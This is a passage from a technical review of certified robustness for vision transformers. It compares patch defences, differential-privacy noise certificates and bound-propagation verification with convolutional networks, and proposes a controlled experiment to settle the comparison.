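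A ViT can also leave out the tokens of fully hidden patches. When a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph is cut into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a visible strip 19 pixels wide touches only 28 or 42 of them. Leaving out the rest made ViT-S about 11 times as fast as ResNet-50 in the same defence. It still took 14 seconds for 1,024 images, compared with 0.4 seconds for an undefended ViT-S, because every image needs 224 votes.

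The patch sizes in the table may not match those in older work. Salman and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 56.2% for an earlier strip-voting defence under 4 by 4 patches, but Huang and colleagues list the same figure under patches of 2.4% of the image, which is 5 by 5. One of the labels must be wrong, so the gain over earlier defences may partly reflect a smaller patch. This does not affect the comparison between ViTs and ResNets.

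Strip voting works badly when the object is small, because most strips then show only background. Huang and colleagues tested this by shrinking CIFAR-10 images and padding them back to 32 by 32 pixels. Shrinking the images to 20 by 20 lowered the certified accuracy of a ResNet with strip voting from 51.9% to 1.0%.

### Hiding one block at a time

PatchCensor, the method of Huang and colleagues, removes one square block of tokens from the attention calculation in every layer and leaves the rest of the image visible.

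PatchCensor's ViT cuts an image into a 14 by 14 grid of tokens, each 16 pixels wide. An attacker's patch up to 48 pixels wide, or 4.6% of the image, can touch at most four tokens in each direction. A block of 4 by 4 tokens fits into the grid in 11 · 11 = 121 positions, and at least one of these hides the attacker's patch completely. PatchCensor runs the network once with the block hidden at each position and once on the full image. It accepts the image if all 122 predictions agree and raises an alarm otherwise.

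Suppose an unaltered image passes with the label "ship" and someone then adds a patch. The run that hides the patch receives the same input as before, so it still returns "ship". If all the runs agree again, they must therefore agree on "ship", so an attacker who can trigger an alarm still can't get a wrong label without triggering one.

This is a weaker promise than strip voting makes. A strip-voting certificate guarantees the right answer despite the patch, which researchers call recovery. PatchCensor guarantees only detection, and its certified accuracy counts images that the network classifies correctly and that pass the test. Huang and colleagues compared their ViT with a ResNet-50 that uses the same masking positions, both before and after extra training on images with missing blocks. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

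| Largest patch, share of image | ViT | ResNet-50 | ViT, extra training | ResNet-50, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94.6% | 79.5% | 95.7% | 90.6% |
| 4.6% | 84.1% | 54.9% | 88.3% | 83.3% |
| 12.8% | 67.4% | 31.3% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| 18.4% | 58.9% | 23.8% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| 25.0% | 48.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 65.6% |

The ViT tolerates missing blocks well without special training. The ResNet can learn to do the same, and with extra training it overtakes the ViT on the largest patches.

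PatchCensor doesn't change the ViT's weights, so clean accuracy stays at 98.7%. But that figure includes correct predictions that trigger an alarm. With protection against patches of up to 4.6% and no extra training, about 16% of unaltered images fail the test and raise a false alarm.

A pass also means less for an image of unknown origin than for a clean test image. Suppose the run that hides the area where the attacker will place a patch labels the clean ship a "truck". The clean image fails the test because the runs disagree. The attacker can then add a patch that makes all the other runs output "truck", and the altered image passes with the wrong label. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier detection methods have the same weakness, and they describe their guarantee as statistical. Only clean images that do not count towards certified accuracy, 15.9% in the case above, can be open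 to this attack.

Strip voting avoids the problem because the difference between an attacked image and its original is symmetric. If an incoming image carries one patch, the clean original is also one patch away from it. A vote lead large enough to withstand any patch on the incoming image therefore proves that the original would get the same label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that existing mask-based recovery methods cannot give this guarantee. Once a patch has changed the network's prediction, masking the patch restores the old prediction, which disagrees with the unmasked one, so the image fails the test.

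MRCert avoids this by using up to four masks at once. If no pair of masks changes the prediction, it treats the image as clean. Otherwise, it looks for a mask under which adding any two more leaves the prediction unchanged, and outputs that prediction. In both cases, it issues a certificate only if the result also holds with one more mask. On ImageNet, it achieved a certified accuracy of 35.1% for images that already carried a patch 16 pixels wide. With 16 masks to choose from, allowing up to four at once instead of up to two raises the number of combinations from 136 to 2,516.

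Other recent work tries to reduce that computation. PatchCleanser, a leading recovery method, tests pairs of masks. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses single masks on a finer grid, so that several of them hide any given patch. For a 224-pixel image, a 35-pixel patch and 91-pixel masks, placing a mask every 56 pixels in each direction takes 16 masks and hides every patch at least once. Halving the spacing takes 64 masks and hides every patch four times. The paper reports certified accuracies up to 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's in tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a smaller version of ImageNet. The networks tested included a ViT.

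Their decision rule, as the paper's overview describes it, may not guarantee the right class. When predictions disagree, the rule returns a class predicted exactly as many times as there are masks that hide the patch, four in this example, because the predictions under those masks should still be correct. But the patch remains at least partly visible under the other 60 masks. If it changed exactly four of those predictions to "truck" and left the rest at "ship", the rule would return "truck". A certificate must exclude this case, so the reported gains depend on the full procedure having a further condition that does.

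Votes from a ViT can also certify that the correct class stays among the top $k$ predictions, as *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows in tests on ImageNet, traffic signs and CIFAR-100.

### Random noise

PixelDP, which Lécuyer and colleagues introduced for other networks in 2019, adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions over many runs. Its proof comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much the result of a randomised computation can depend on small changes to its input. Let $p_i$ be the average score of class $i$, between 0 and 1, on the original image, and $p'_i$ its average on an altered one. With enough noise, two constants $\kappa$ and $\tau$ satisfy

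$$p_i \le e^{\kappa} p'_i + \tau, \qquad p'_i \le e^{\kappa} p_i + \tau$$

for every alteration within the chosen radius. The correct class therefore keeps a score of at least $e^{-\kappa}(p_c - \tau)$, and a rival reaches at most $e^{\kappa} p_i + \tau$. The prediction is safe if the first is larger than the second, which means

$$p_c > e^{2\kappa} p_i + (1 + e^{\kappa})\,\tau$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, if a rival class has an average score of 0.2, the correct class must score above 0.68 for a certificate. With $\kappa = 1$, the required score would exceed 1, so no certificate would be possible.

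Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to ViTs in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*. They used a small network that splits a CIFAR-10 image into 64 patches and represents each token with 192 numbers. They added the noise directly after the patch embedding and left the attention layers unchanged. This position matters because the proof needs a limit on how much a change to the pixels can change the numbers that receive the noise, and that limit is easy to calculate and enforce for the linear embedding. When they instead added the noise after the first attention layer, without such a limit, training made the network insensitive to it. Accuracy stayed high at every noise level, but they could not certify any robustness without the limit.

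PixelDP can use Gaussian or Laplace noise. The Gaussian version limits how far the tokens move in the ℓ2 norm, while the Laplace version limits the sum of their absolute movements. For the Laplace version, the original method adds up all the weights that connect an input colour channel to the tokens, over every position in the patch. This counts too many weights for a ViT, where each pixel belongs to one patch and occupies one position in it. With patches of 4 by 4 pixels, the sum covers 16 positions when only one applies.

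The resulting bound is valid but far too loose. After every training step, PixelDP shrinks the embedding's weights until the bound equals 1. A bound that is too large makes the weights too small, and the noise drowns out the image. Yan and colleagues kept the lowest level of Laplace noise and changed only the bound:

| Limit on the embedding | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Inherited bound | 28.9% |
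| Exact sum for non-overlapping patches | 70.8% |
| ℓ2 limit, as in the Gaussian version | 85.5% |
| No noise | 92.9% |

A ResNet-50 had hidden the problem, because its first layer has fewer weights to add up. It reached 85.3% with the inherited bound.

The ℓ2 limit restored accuracy but left the Laplace version without a proof, since the original proof needs a limit on the sum of absolute movements. Converting one limit into the other multiplies it by the square root of the number of values that receive noise. With 64 · 192 = 12,288 values, that is a factor of 111. Yan and colleagues avoided this by adapting a result from privacy research. If the tokens move by at most $S$ in the ℓ2 norm and the Laplace noise has scale $b$, the guarantee holds with

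$$\kappa = \frac{S^2}{2b^2} + \frac{S}{b}\sqrt{2\ln(1/\tau)}$$

The number of values does not appear. Each value adds its own small random term to the difference between the two images, and these terms largely cancel over thousands of values.

With moderate noise, the repaired network certified 69.3% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.02 and 51.7% at 0.05. A simpler method, which adds Gaussian noise directly to the pixels, certified 75.8% at 0.05 with the same architecture and almost the same ordinary accuracy. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and present their work as an explanation of the failure rather than a better defence. Adversarial training raised the Gaussian version's certified accuracy at 0.05 from 45.0% to 53.3%, while a longer training schedule without attacks reached 57.7%. All figures come from single training runs.

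These certificates also carry a small risk of error. Exact scores would require averaging over infinitely many runs, so Yan and colleagues estimated them from 300 and calculated 95% confidence limits for each image. If 4,000 of the 10,000 test images were not robust, the method could wrongly certify up to 200 of them on average, though the real number would probably be lower because such limits are usually cautious.

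### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. The table shows how large a change each certificate allows, in steps of 1/255, when an attacker alters one value or spreads the change evenly over all of them.

| Certificate | One value alone | All 3,072 values, each | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel box, epsilon 1/255 | 1 | 1 | Deterministic |
| CertViT and LipShiFT, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 36 | 0.65 | Deterministic, if the Lipschitz constant is valid |
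| Repaired PixelDP, ℓ2 radius 0.05 | 12.75 | 0.23 | At least 95% confidence for each image |
| Strip voting, one patch | Any | Not covered | Deterministic |
| PatchCensor, one patch | Any | Not covered | Deterministic for clean images that pass, statistical for incoming ones |

None of these sets contains the pixel box or is contained in it, so the percentages can't be compared directly. The networks are also very different. The ViTs in the verification competition have about 70,000 parameters, LipShiFT has 49 million, and PatchCensor's ViT has 87 million and was pretrained on ImageNet.

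An ℓ2 certificate also covers a pixel box if the certificate's radius is large enough. The corners of the box with an epsilon of 1/255 are an ℓ2 distance of $\sqrt{3072}/255 = 0.217$ from the original image, so a slightly larger radius would cover the whole box. Neither CertViT nor LipShiFT reports certified accuracy at that radius on CIFAR-10. Yan and colleagues tested their Gaussian networks at a radius of 0.20 and certified no images.

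## Are vision transformers harder to certify than convolutional networks of similar size?

Small ViTs are probably harder to certify than convolutional networks with the same number of parameters, but the available comparisons are inconclusive. The best convolutional network has a certified accuracy of 66% on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 2/255. The best comparable figure for a ViT is the 15% that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report at an epsilon of 0.005, or about 1.3/255. Most of that gap could come from training, because only the convolutional network was trained to be easy to certify.

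### What a verifier has to relax

A convolution is linear because it computes each output as a weighted sum of neighbouring values, using the same trained weights for every image. CROWN therefore handles it exactly. Average pooling, residual sums and batch normalisation at test time are linear too. In a typical convolutional network, the verifier relaxes only the activations, which are usually ReLUs.

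Attention also computes weighted sums, but its weights depend on the image. The verifier therefore has to relax the products that form the scores, the exponentials in softmax, and the products of weights and values. The table shows how many of these operations there are in the example block, which has 16 tokens of 32 numbers, four heads and an MLP of width 64. The last column gives the counts when a 2 by 2 convolution over the grid of tokens replaces attention. This convolution has 32 · 32 · 4 = 4,096 weights, as many as the four 32 by 32 matrices of a standard attention layer.

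| Relaxed operation | With attention | With a convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key products | 8,192 | 0 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 0 |
| Weight-value products | 8,192 | 0 |
| ReLU units in the MLP | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Total | 18,432 | 1,024 |

A verifier that splits softmax into separate steps also has to relax 64 reciprocals and another 1,024 products. With $n$ tokens, this block has $64n^2$ products in attention and $64n$ ReLU units, or $n$ products per ReLU unit. Smaller patches increase this ratio because they produce more tokens. With 64 tokens, the block has 262,144 products and 4,096 ReLU units.

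But convolutional networks often work at a much higher resolution. A single layer with 32 channels on a full 32 by 32 image has 32,768 ReLU units, more than all the relaxed operations in the example block. Convolutional networks therefore have fewer operations to relax only when both networks work on the same small grid.

Many of those ReLU units are linear because their inputs never change sign, so they add no approximation error. A product is linear only if one of its factors is constant, which rarely happens when every pixel can change.

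The errors also grow at different rates as the ranges widen. If the input to a ReLU unit has a range of width $w$, the line above the unit is too high by at most $w/4$. If both factors of a product have ranges of width $w$, the plane above it can be too high by $w^2$. At a width of 0.1, the maximum error is 0.025 for the ReLU unit and 0.01 for the product. At a width of 1, it is 0.25 for the ReLU unit and 1 for the product. A larger epsilon widens the ranges, so it should loosen the bounds on attention faster than those on a convolution.

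### What training does for a convolutional network

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, trained one convolutional architecture, the seven-layer CNN-7, with two adversarial and six certified training methods. They tuned each method systematically and used the same branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BaB, throughout. These are three of their results on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 2/255:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
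|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |

MTL-IBP combines the loss on attacked images with the loss from interval bounds:

$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \tau\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

Training with a small $\tau$ is close to adversarial training, and training with $\tau = 1$ is pure IBP training. The mixture keeps most of the clean accuracy of adversarial training and nearly closes the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy.

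The adversarially trained network withstands the attack on the most images but yields almost no certificates. The "about 0%" comes from a small test where the verifier failed on each of the first ten images after 1,000 seconds. If the true rate were 26%, ten failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. But even 26% would be far below the 64.4% for another network with the same architecture.

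De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes the same problem more generally. Adversarial training makes networks resist attacks well, but verifiers cannot certify them in a reasonable time. Mao and colleagues also found that networks with certified training have fewer active units, which may partly explain the problem, because a unit that stays off for every allowed image needs no relaxation.

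More recent networks do slightly better. Ladner and colleagues list four CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP. For each network, alpha,beta-CROWN was run on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Epsilon | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
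| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the wider network has lower certified accuracy but may not be less robust. If every image that timed out were robust, its true robust accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network. Extra width can make a convolutional network harder to certify, as it may have done for the largest attention network of Wei and colleagues.

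On MNIST, Mao and colleagues reached certified accuracies of 98.5% at an epsilon of 0.1 and 94.0% at 0.3. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's hybrid verifier certified about 11% for ViT blocks at an epsilon of only 0.02. The table lists the differences behind the corresponding gap on CIFAR-10.

| | CNN-7 | Single ViT block |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 66.0% | 15.0% |
| Epsilon | 2/255 (0.0078) | 0.005 |
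| Parameters | Not listed | On the order of 10,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 83.5% | 34.6% |
| Training | MTL-IBP | No adversarial or certified training mentioned |
| Images | All 10,000, in colour | First 100 for each of five runs, in greyscale |
| Filtering | None | None |
| Verifier | alpha,beta-CROWN, up to 1,000 seconds | Better of CROWN and Vertex-CROWN, no branching |

Counting only correctly classified images removes the difference in filtering and gives certified shares of 79% for the convolutional network and 40% for the ViT. The ViT figure is 75 of 188 correctly classified cases. Those 188 are 37.6% of the 500 cases tested, slightly above the networks' overall clean accuracy of 34.6%. The gap between the ViT and the convolutional network is still large, but all the other differences in the table could contribute to it.

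Adversarially trained networks give the opposite ranking. For the adversarially trained medium attention network of Wei and colleagues, GenBaB proved 91% of MNIST cases at an epsilon of 0.02. For the adversarially trained CNN-7, MN-BaB could not certify any of the first ten MNIST images at 0.1, although 99% of test images survived the attack. The attention network is much shallower and its epsilon is a fifth as large, so these results don't show that attention is easier to certify, only that depth, epsilon and training can outweigh the choice between attention and convolution.

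### One verifier on both architectures

The annual competition runs the same tool on convolutional networks and ViTs with the same hardware and time limit, which makes the results easier to compare. In 2026, alpha,beta-CROWN proved 127 of 200 cases for two CIFAR-100 ResNets and found counterexamples in another 33. For a ResNet on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it proved 139 of 200 cases and found counterexamples in another 38. On the ViT benchmark, it proved 123 of 200 cases, up from 79 in 2023.

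The ResNet benchmarks contain some cases that no sound verifier can prove. The next table therefore excludes the 33 CIFAR-100 cases and 39 TinyImageNet cases in which the most successful tool found a counterexample.

| Tool | CIFAR-100 ResNets, share of 167 | TinyImageNet ResNet, share of 161 | CIFAR-10 ViTs, share of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Vibecheck | 75% | 86% | 56% |
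| NeuralSAT | 62% | 62% | 32% |
| PyRAT | 53% | 47% | 35% |

All four tools proved a smaller share of the ViT cases, although the ViTs are far smaller and have fewer classes. ACT's results would reverse the ranking, since it reported proofs for all 200 ViT cases but only 35 for the CIFAR-100 ResNets. Marabou also reported 200 ViT proofs in 2023, but they turned out to be unreliable. The organisers recorded ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples for ACT on other benchmarks in 2026, so its ViT result needs independent confirmation before it counts as evidence.

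The benchmarks still differ in several ways:

| | CIFAR-100 ResNets | CIFAR-10 ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Margins per certificate | 99 | 9 |
| Clean accuracy | Not in the 2026 description | 59.8% and 62.2% |
| Training | With CROWN bounds | Mainly adversarial, with a small IBP term for one network |
| Epsilon | Not in the 2026 description | 1/255 |
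| Removed cases | Those that CROWN can prove | Those that a CROWN-like method can prove or an attack can break |
| Time limit | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |

The ResNets' size and number of classes should make them harder to certify, but their training should make them easier. Because they were trained with CROWN bounds, CROWN can probably prove robustness for many of their images, and the filter removes those images. The remaining images could be unusually hard for a network trained this way. The competition results are therefore consistent with ViTs being harder to certify, but they do not show how much of the difference comes from attention.

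Other benchmarks show that convolutional networks vary widely in how hard they are to certify. Alpha,beta-CROWN proved all 18 cases for VGG-16, a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, although some of those cases let only one pixel change. On a traffic-sign benchmark with about a million parameters per network, no tool proved any of the 45 cases, and alpha,beta-CROWN found counterexamples in 36. Those networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1, and their description doesn't mention robust training.

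One benchmark includes both convolutional networks and networks containing a vision transformer, all built for the same task. Each network generates an image of a car at a requested distance and then estimates the distance from the image. Alpha,beta-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 cases, even though the networks have 500,000 to 68 million parameters. But the input consists of only five numbers, so a verifier can split the input ranges directly. That approach is impractical for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. The benchmark's totals also don't separate the two architectures.

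### The GeLU ResNet

Shi and colleagues (2024) ran GenBaB on their ViTs and on a small convolutional network, a ResNet with two residual blocks and GeLU activations. On this ResNet, alpha,beta-CROWN verified 24 instances without branching, and GenBaB raised this to 74.

| | GeLU ResNet | Four ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without branching | 24 | 22 in total |
| Verified with GenBaB | 74 | 242 in total |
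| Number of cases | Not reported | 300 |
| Parameters | Not reported | Not reported |
| Clean accuracy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Training | PGD at 2/255 | PGD at 1/255 |
| Activation | GeLU | ReLU in the MLP |
| Filtering | Not reported | Cases that CROWN proved or PGD broke |
| Verifier | GenBaB | GenBaB |

If the researchers applied the same limit of 100 cases to the ResNet, GenBaB proved at least 74% of them. That would be within the 73% to 90% range for the four ViTs, even though the ResNet was tested at twice the epsilon. The ResNet would then seem no harder to certify than the ViTs, and perhaps easier.

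The activation functions make even this cautious interpretation difficult. Splitting a ReLU unit's input range at zero removes all of its relaxation error, but splitting a GeLU unit's range removes only part of it. The ResNet might have yielded more proofs with ReLU, which would widen any advantage it has over the ViTs.

There is also no reliable way to correct for differences in epsilon. In the same paper's results for fully connected networks, raising epsilon from 1/255 to 2/255 reduced the number of verified instances from 82 to 65 with GeLU and from 49 to 26 with tanh, but increased it from 60 to 65 with sine. The number can increase because a larger epsilon also changes which instances pass the filter.

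The fully connected networks at 1/255 had the same style of training, filter and verifier as the ViTs. On twelve of them, GenBaB verified between 10 and 82 of 100 cases per network, and most had a lower verified share than any of the ViTs. All twelve use activations other than ReLU, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, some networks without attention are clearly harder for GenBaB to verify than these ViTs.

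Results on MNIST overlap as well. On a small convolutional network with sigmoid activations, GenBaB proved 92 (95%) of the 97 cases that survived an attack at an epsilon of 0.014. With tanh activations, it proved 75 (77%) of 98 at an epsilon of 0.005. Both shares fall within the range for the three attention networks of Wei and colleagues, which is 48% to 97% at an epsilon of 0.02. However, the convolutional networks had different activations and smaller epsilons, and they were tested on 100 images instead of 500.

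### The comparison that would settle it

None of these studies trains a ViT and a convolutional network of similar size in the same way and then runs the same verifier on both with the same images and epsilon. *CertViT* comes closest. It uses a single procedure for both kinds of network, and its convolutional network reached about twice the certified accuracy of a larger ViT. But its certificates cover ℓ2 changes and its ViT doesn't use ordinary attention, so the result may not apply to bound propagation.

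The STR-Cert results don't fill the gap, because the convolutional networks in that study also contain LSTM layers.

A direct test could compare three versions of the example block with the same patches, MLP and classifier. The first would use ordinary attention, and the second would use the 2 by 2 convolution with the same number of weights. The third would keep attention's values but replace its image-dependent weights with trained constants, one for each pair of tokens in each head. Every token could still draw on every other, but the step would be linear. If this third version were as easy to certify as the convolution, the looseness would have to come from the image-dependent weights rather than from mixing information across the whole image.

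Researchers would then train each version adversarially and with a certified method such as MTL-IBP, using the same epsilon and the same effort on tuning. Equal effort matters because results from a single setting can mislead. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that researchers should compare training methods across the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. They look for Pareto-optimal settings, where no other setting tried improves one accuracy without lowering the other. Of the two CNN-7 networks at 2/255, the wide one has higher clean accuracy and the narrow one has higher certified accuracy, so neither beats the other on both. The same could easily happen with a ViT and a convolutional network, so the fairest comparison would be of certified accuracy at equal clean accuracy.

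Every network should be tested on the same images, with no filtering. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a rate near one half is about 1.6 percentage points. Five training runs of each version with each of the two methods would give 30 networks. At up to 100 seconds per image, verification would take at most 35 days on one graphics card, and much less in practice because the verifier decides many images quickly.

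For each network, the researchers would report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. Suppose that after adversarial training both networks have 60% accuracy under attack, but the verifier certifies 55% for the convolutional network and 45% for the ViT. Looser bounds on the ViT would then be the likely cause, as long as the attack was equally strong on both. If the ViT instead had 50% accuracy under attack and 45% certified accuracy, its bounds would be about as tight as those of the convolutional network, and the ViT itself would be less robust. If certified training closed most of the gap in certified accuracy, the cause would be how the ViT was trained.

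### Loose bounds, little training or weak networks?

"ViTs are harder to certify" can mean that verifiers compute looser bounds for them, that researchers have put less effort into training them for certification, or that they have counterexamples on more images. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

The evidence is strongest for the difference in training effort. *CTBENCH*, by Mao and colleagues, compared six certified training methods on one convolutional architecture. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this took up to 250 evaluations of different settings for each combination of dataset and epsilon. Kaulen and colleagues then searched further, and often found better settings and smaller differences between methods than earlier papers had. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the reported certified accuracy of MTL-IBP on CNN-7 rose from 63.2% in the original work to 64.4% in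 *CTBENCH* and 66.0% in the competition report. Some of the later gains may come from a different verifier, but the training loss stayed the same.

ViTs have received far less attention than convolutional networks for changes bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. The competition includes one ViT trained with an IBP term, which has a weight of only 0.01. Methods developed for convolutional networks could be worth trying. SABR, another method in *CTBENCH*, computes interval bounds only on a small box around an attacked image, not on the whole set of allowed images. The smaller box gives narrower bounds, which might suit a transformer whose interval bounds start out very loose.

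De Palma proposes using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network, called the student, learns to keep its last internal features close to the teacher's on the original image, even when someone alters the pixels. If $h$ and $h^t$ are the features of the student and the teacher, the method aims to limit

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|h(x') - h^t(x)\|_2^2$$

Finding this maximum exactly is too hard, so the method estimates it from an attacked image and interval bounds. If the teacher's value for one feature is 0.4 and the student's interval is 0.2 to 0.8, the largest possible squared difference is 0.16. If IBP returned an interval of −20 to 20, as it might for a transformer, the largest squared difference would be about 416 and would far outweigh the rest of the loss.

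Mixing the interval with the student's feature on the attacked image narrows the range. If that feature is 0.5 and the interval gets a weight of 0.01, the mixed range is 0.295 to 0.695 and the largest squared difference is 0.087. But such a small weight also does little to make the network tighten its intervals. De Palma found that teachers significantly improve the trade-off between robustness and accuracy for ReLU networks. Whether they would help a ViT is an open question.

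The lack of training effort may itself result from loose bounds, since a transformer's interval bounds are so poor at the start of training. Bounds on attention are probably looser than those on convolution, because the verifier has to relax thousands of products that a convolution doesn't have. The lower ViT scores of four competition tools also support this. These results don't show how much looser the bounds would be in a ViT than in a convolutional network with the same training.

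Little evidence supports the claim that ViTs are less robust. Low verification rates often occur on networks that withstand attacks well, such as the largest attention network of Wei and colleagues. Under strip voting, which needs no bounds on the network, ViTs achieved higher certified accuracy than ResNets of similar size. Neither result compares the two architectures under the same ℓ∞ attack, so ViTs could still be somewhat more or less robust. The 77 ViT cases that alpha,beta-CROWN left undecided in 2026 are not evidence that ViTs are less robust, because the benchmark contains only cases that survived an attack.
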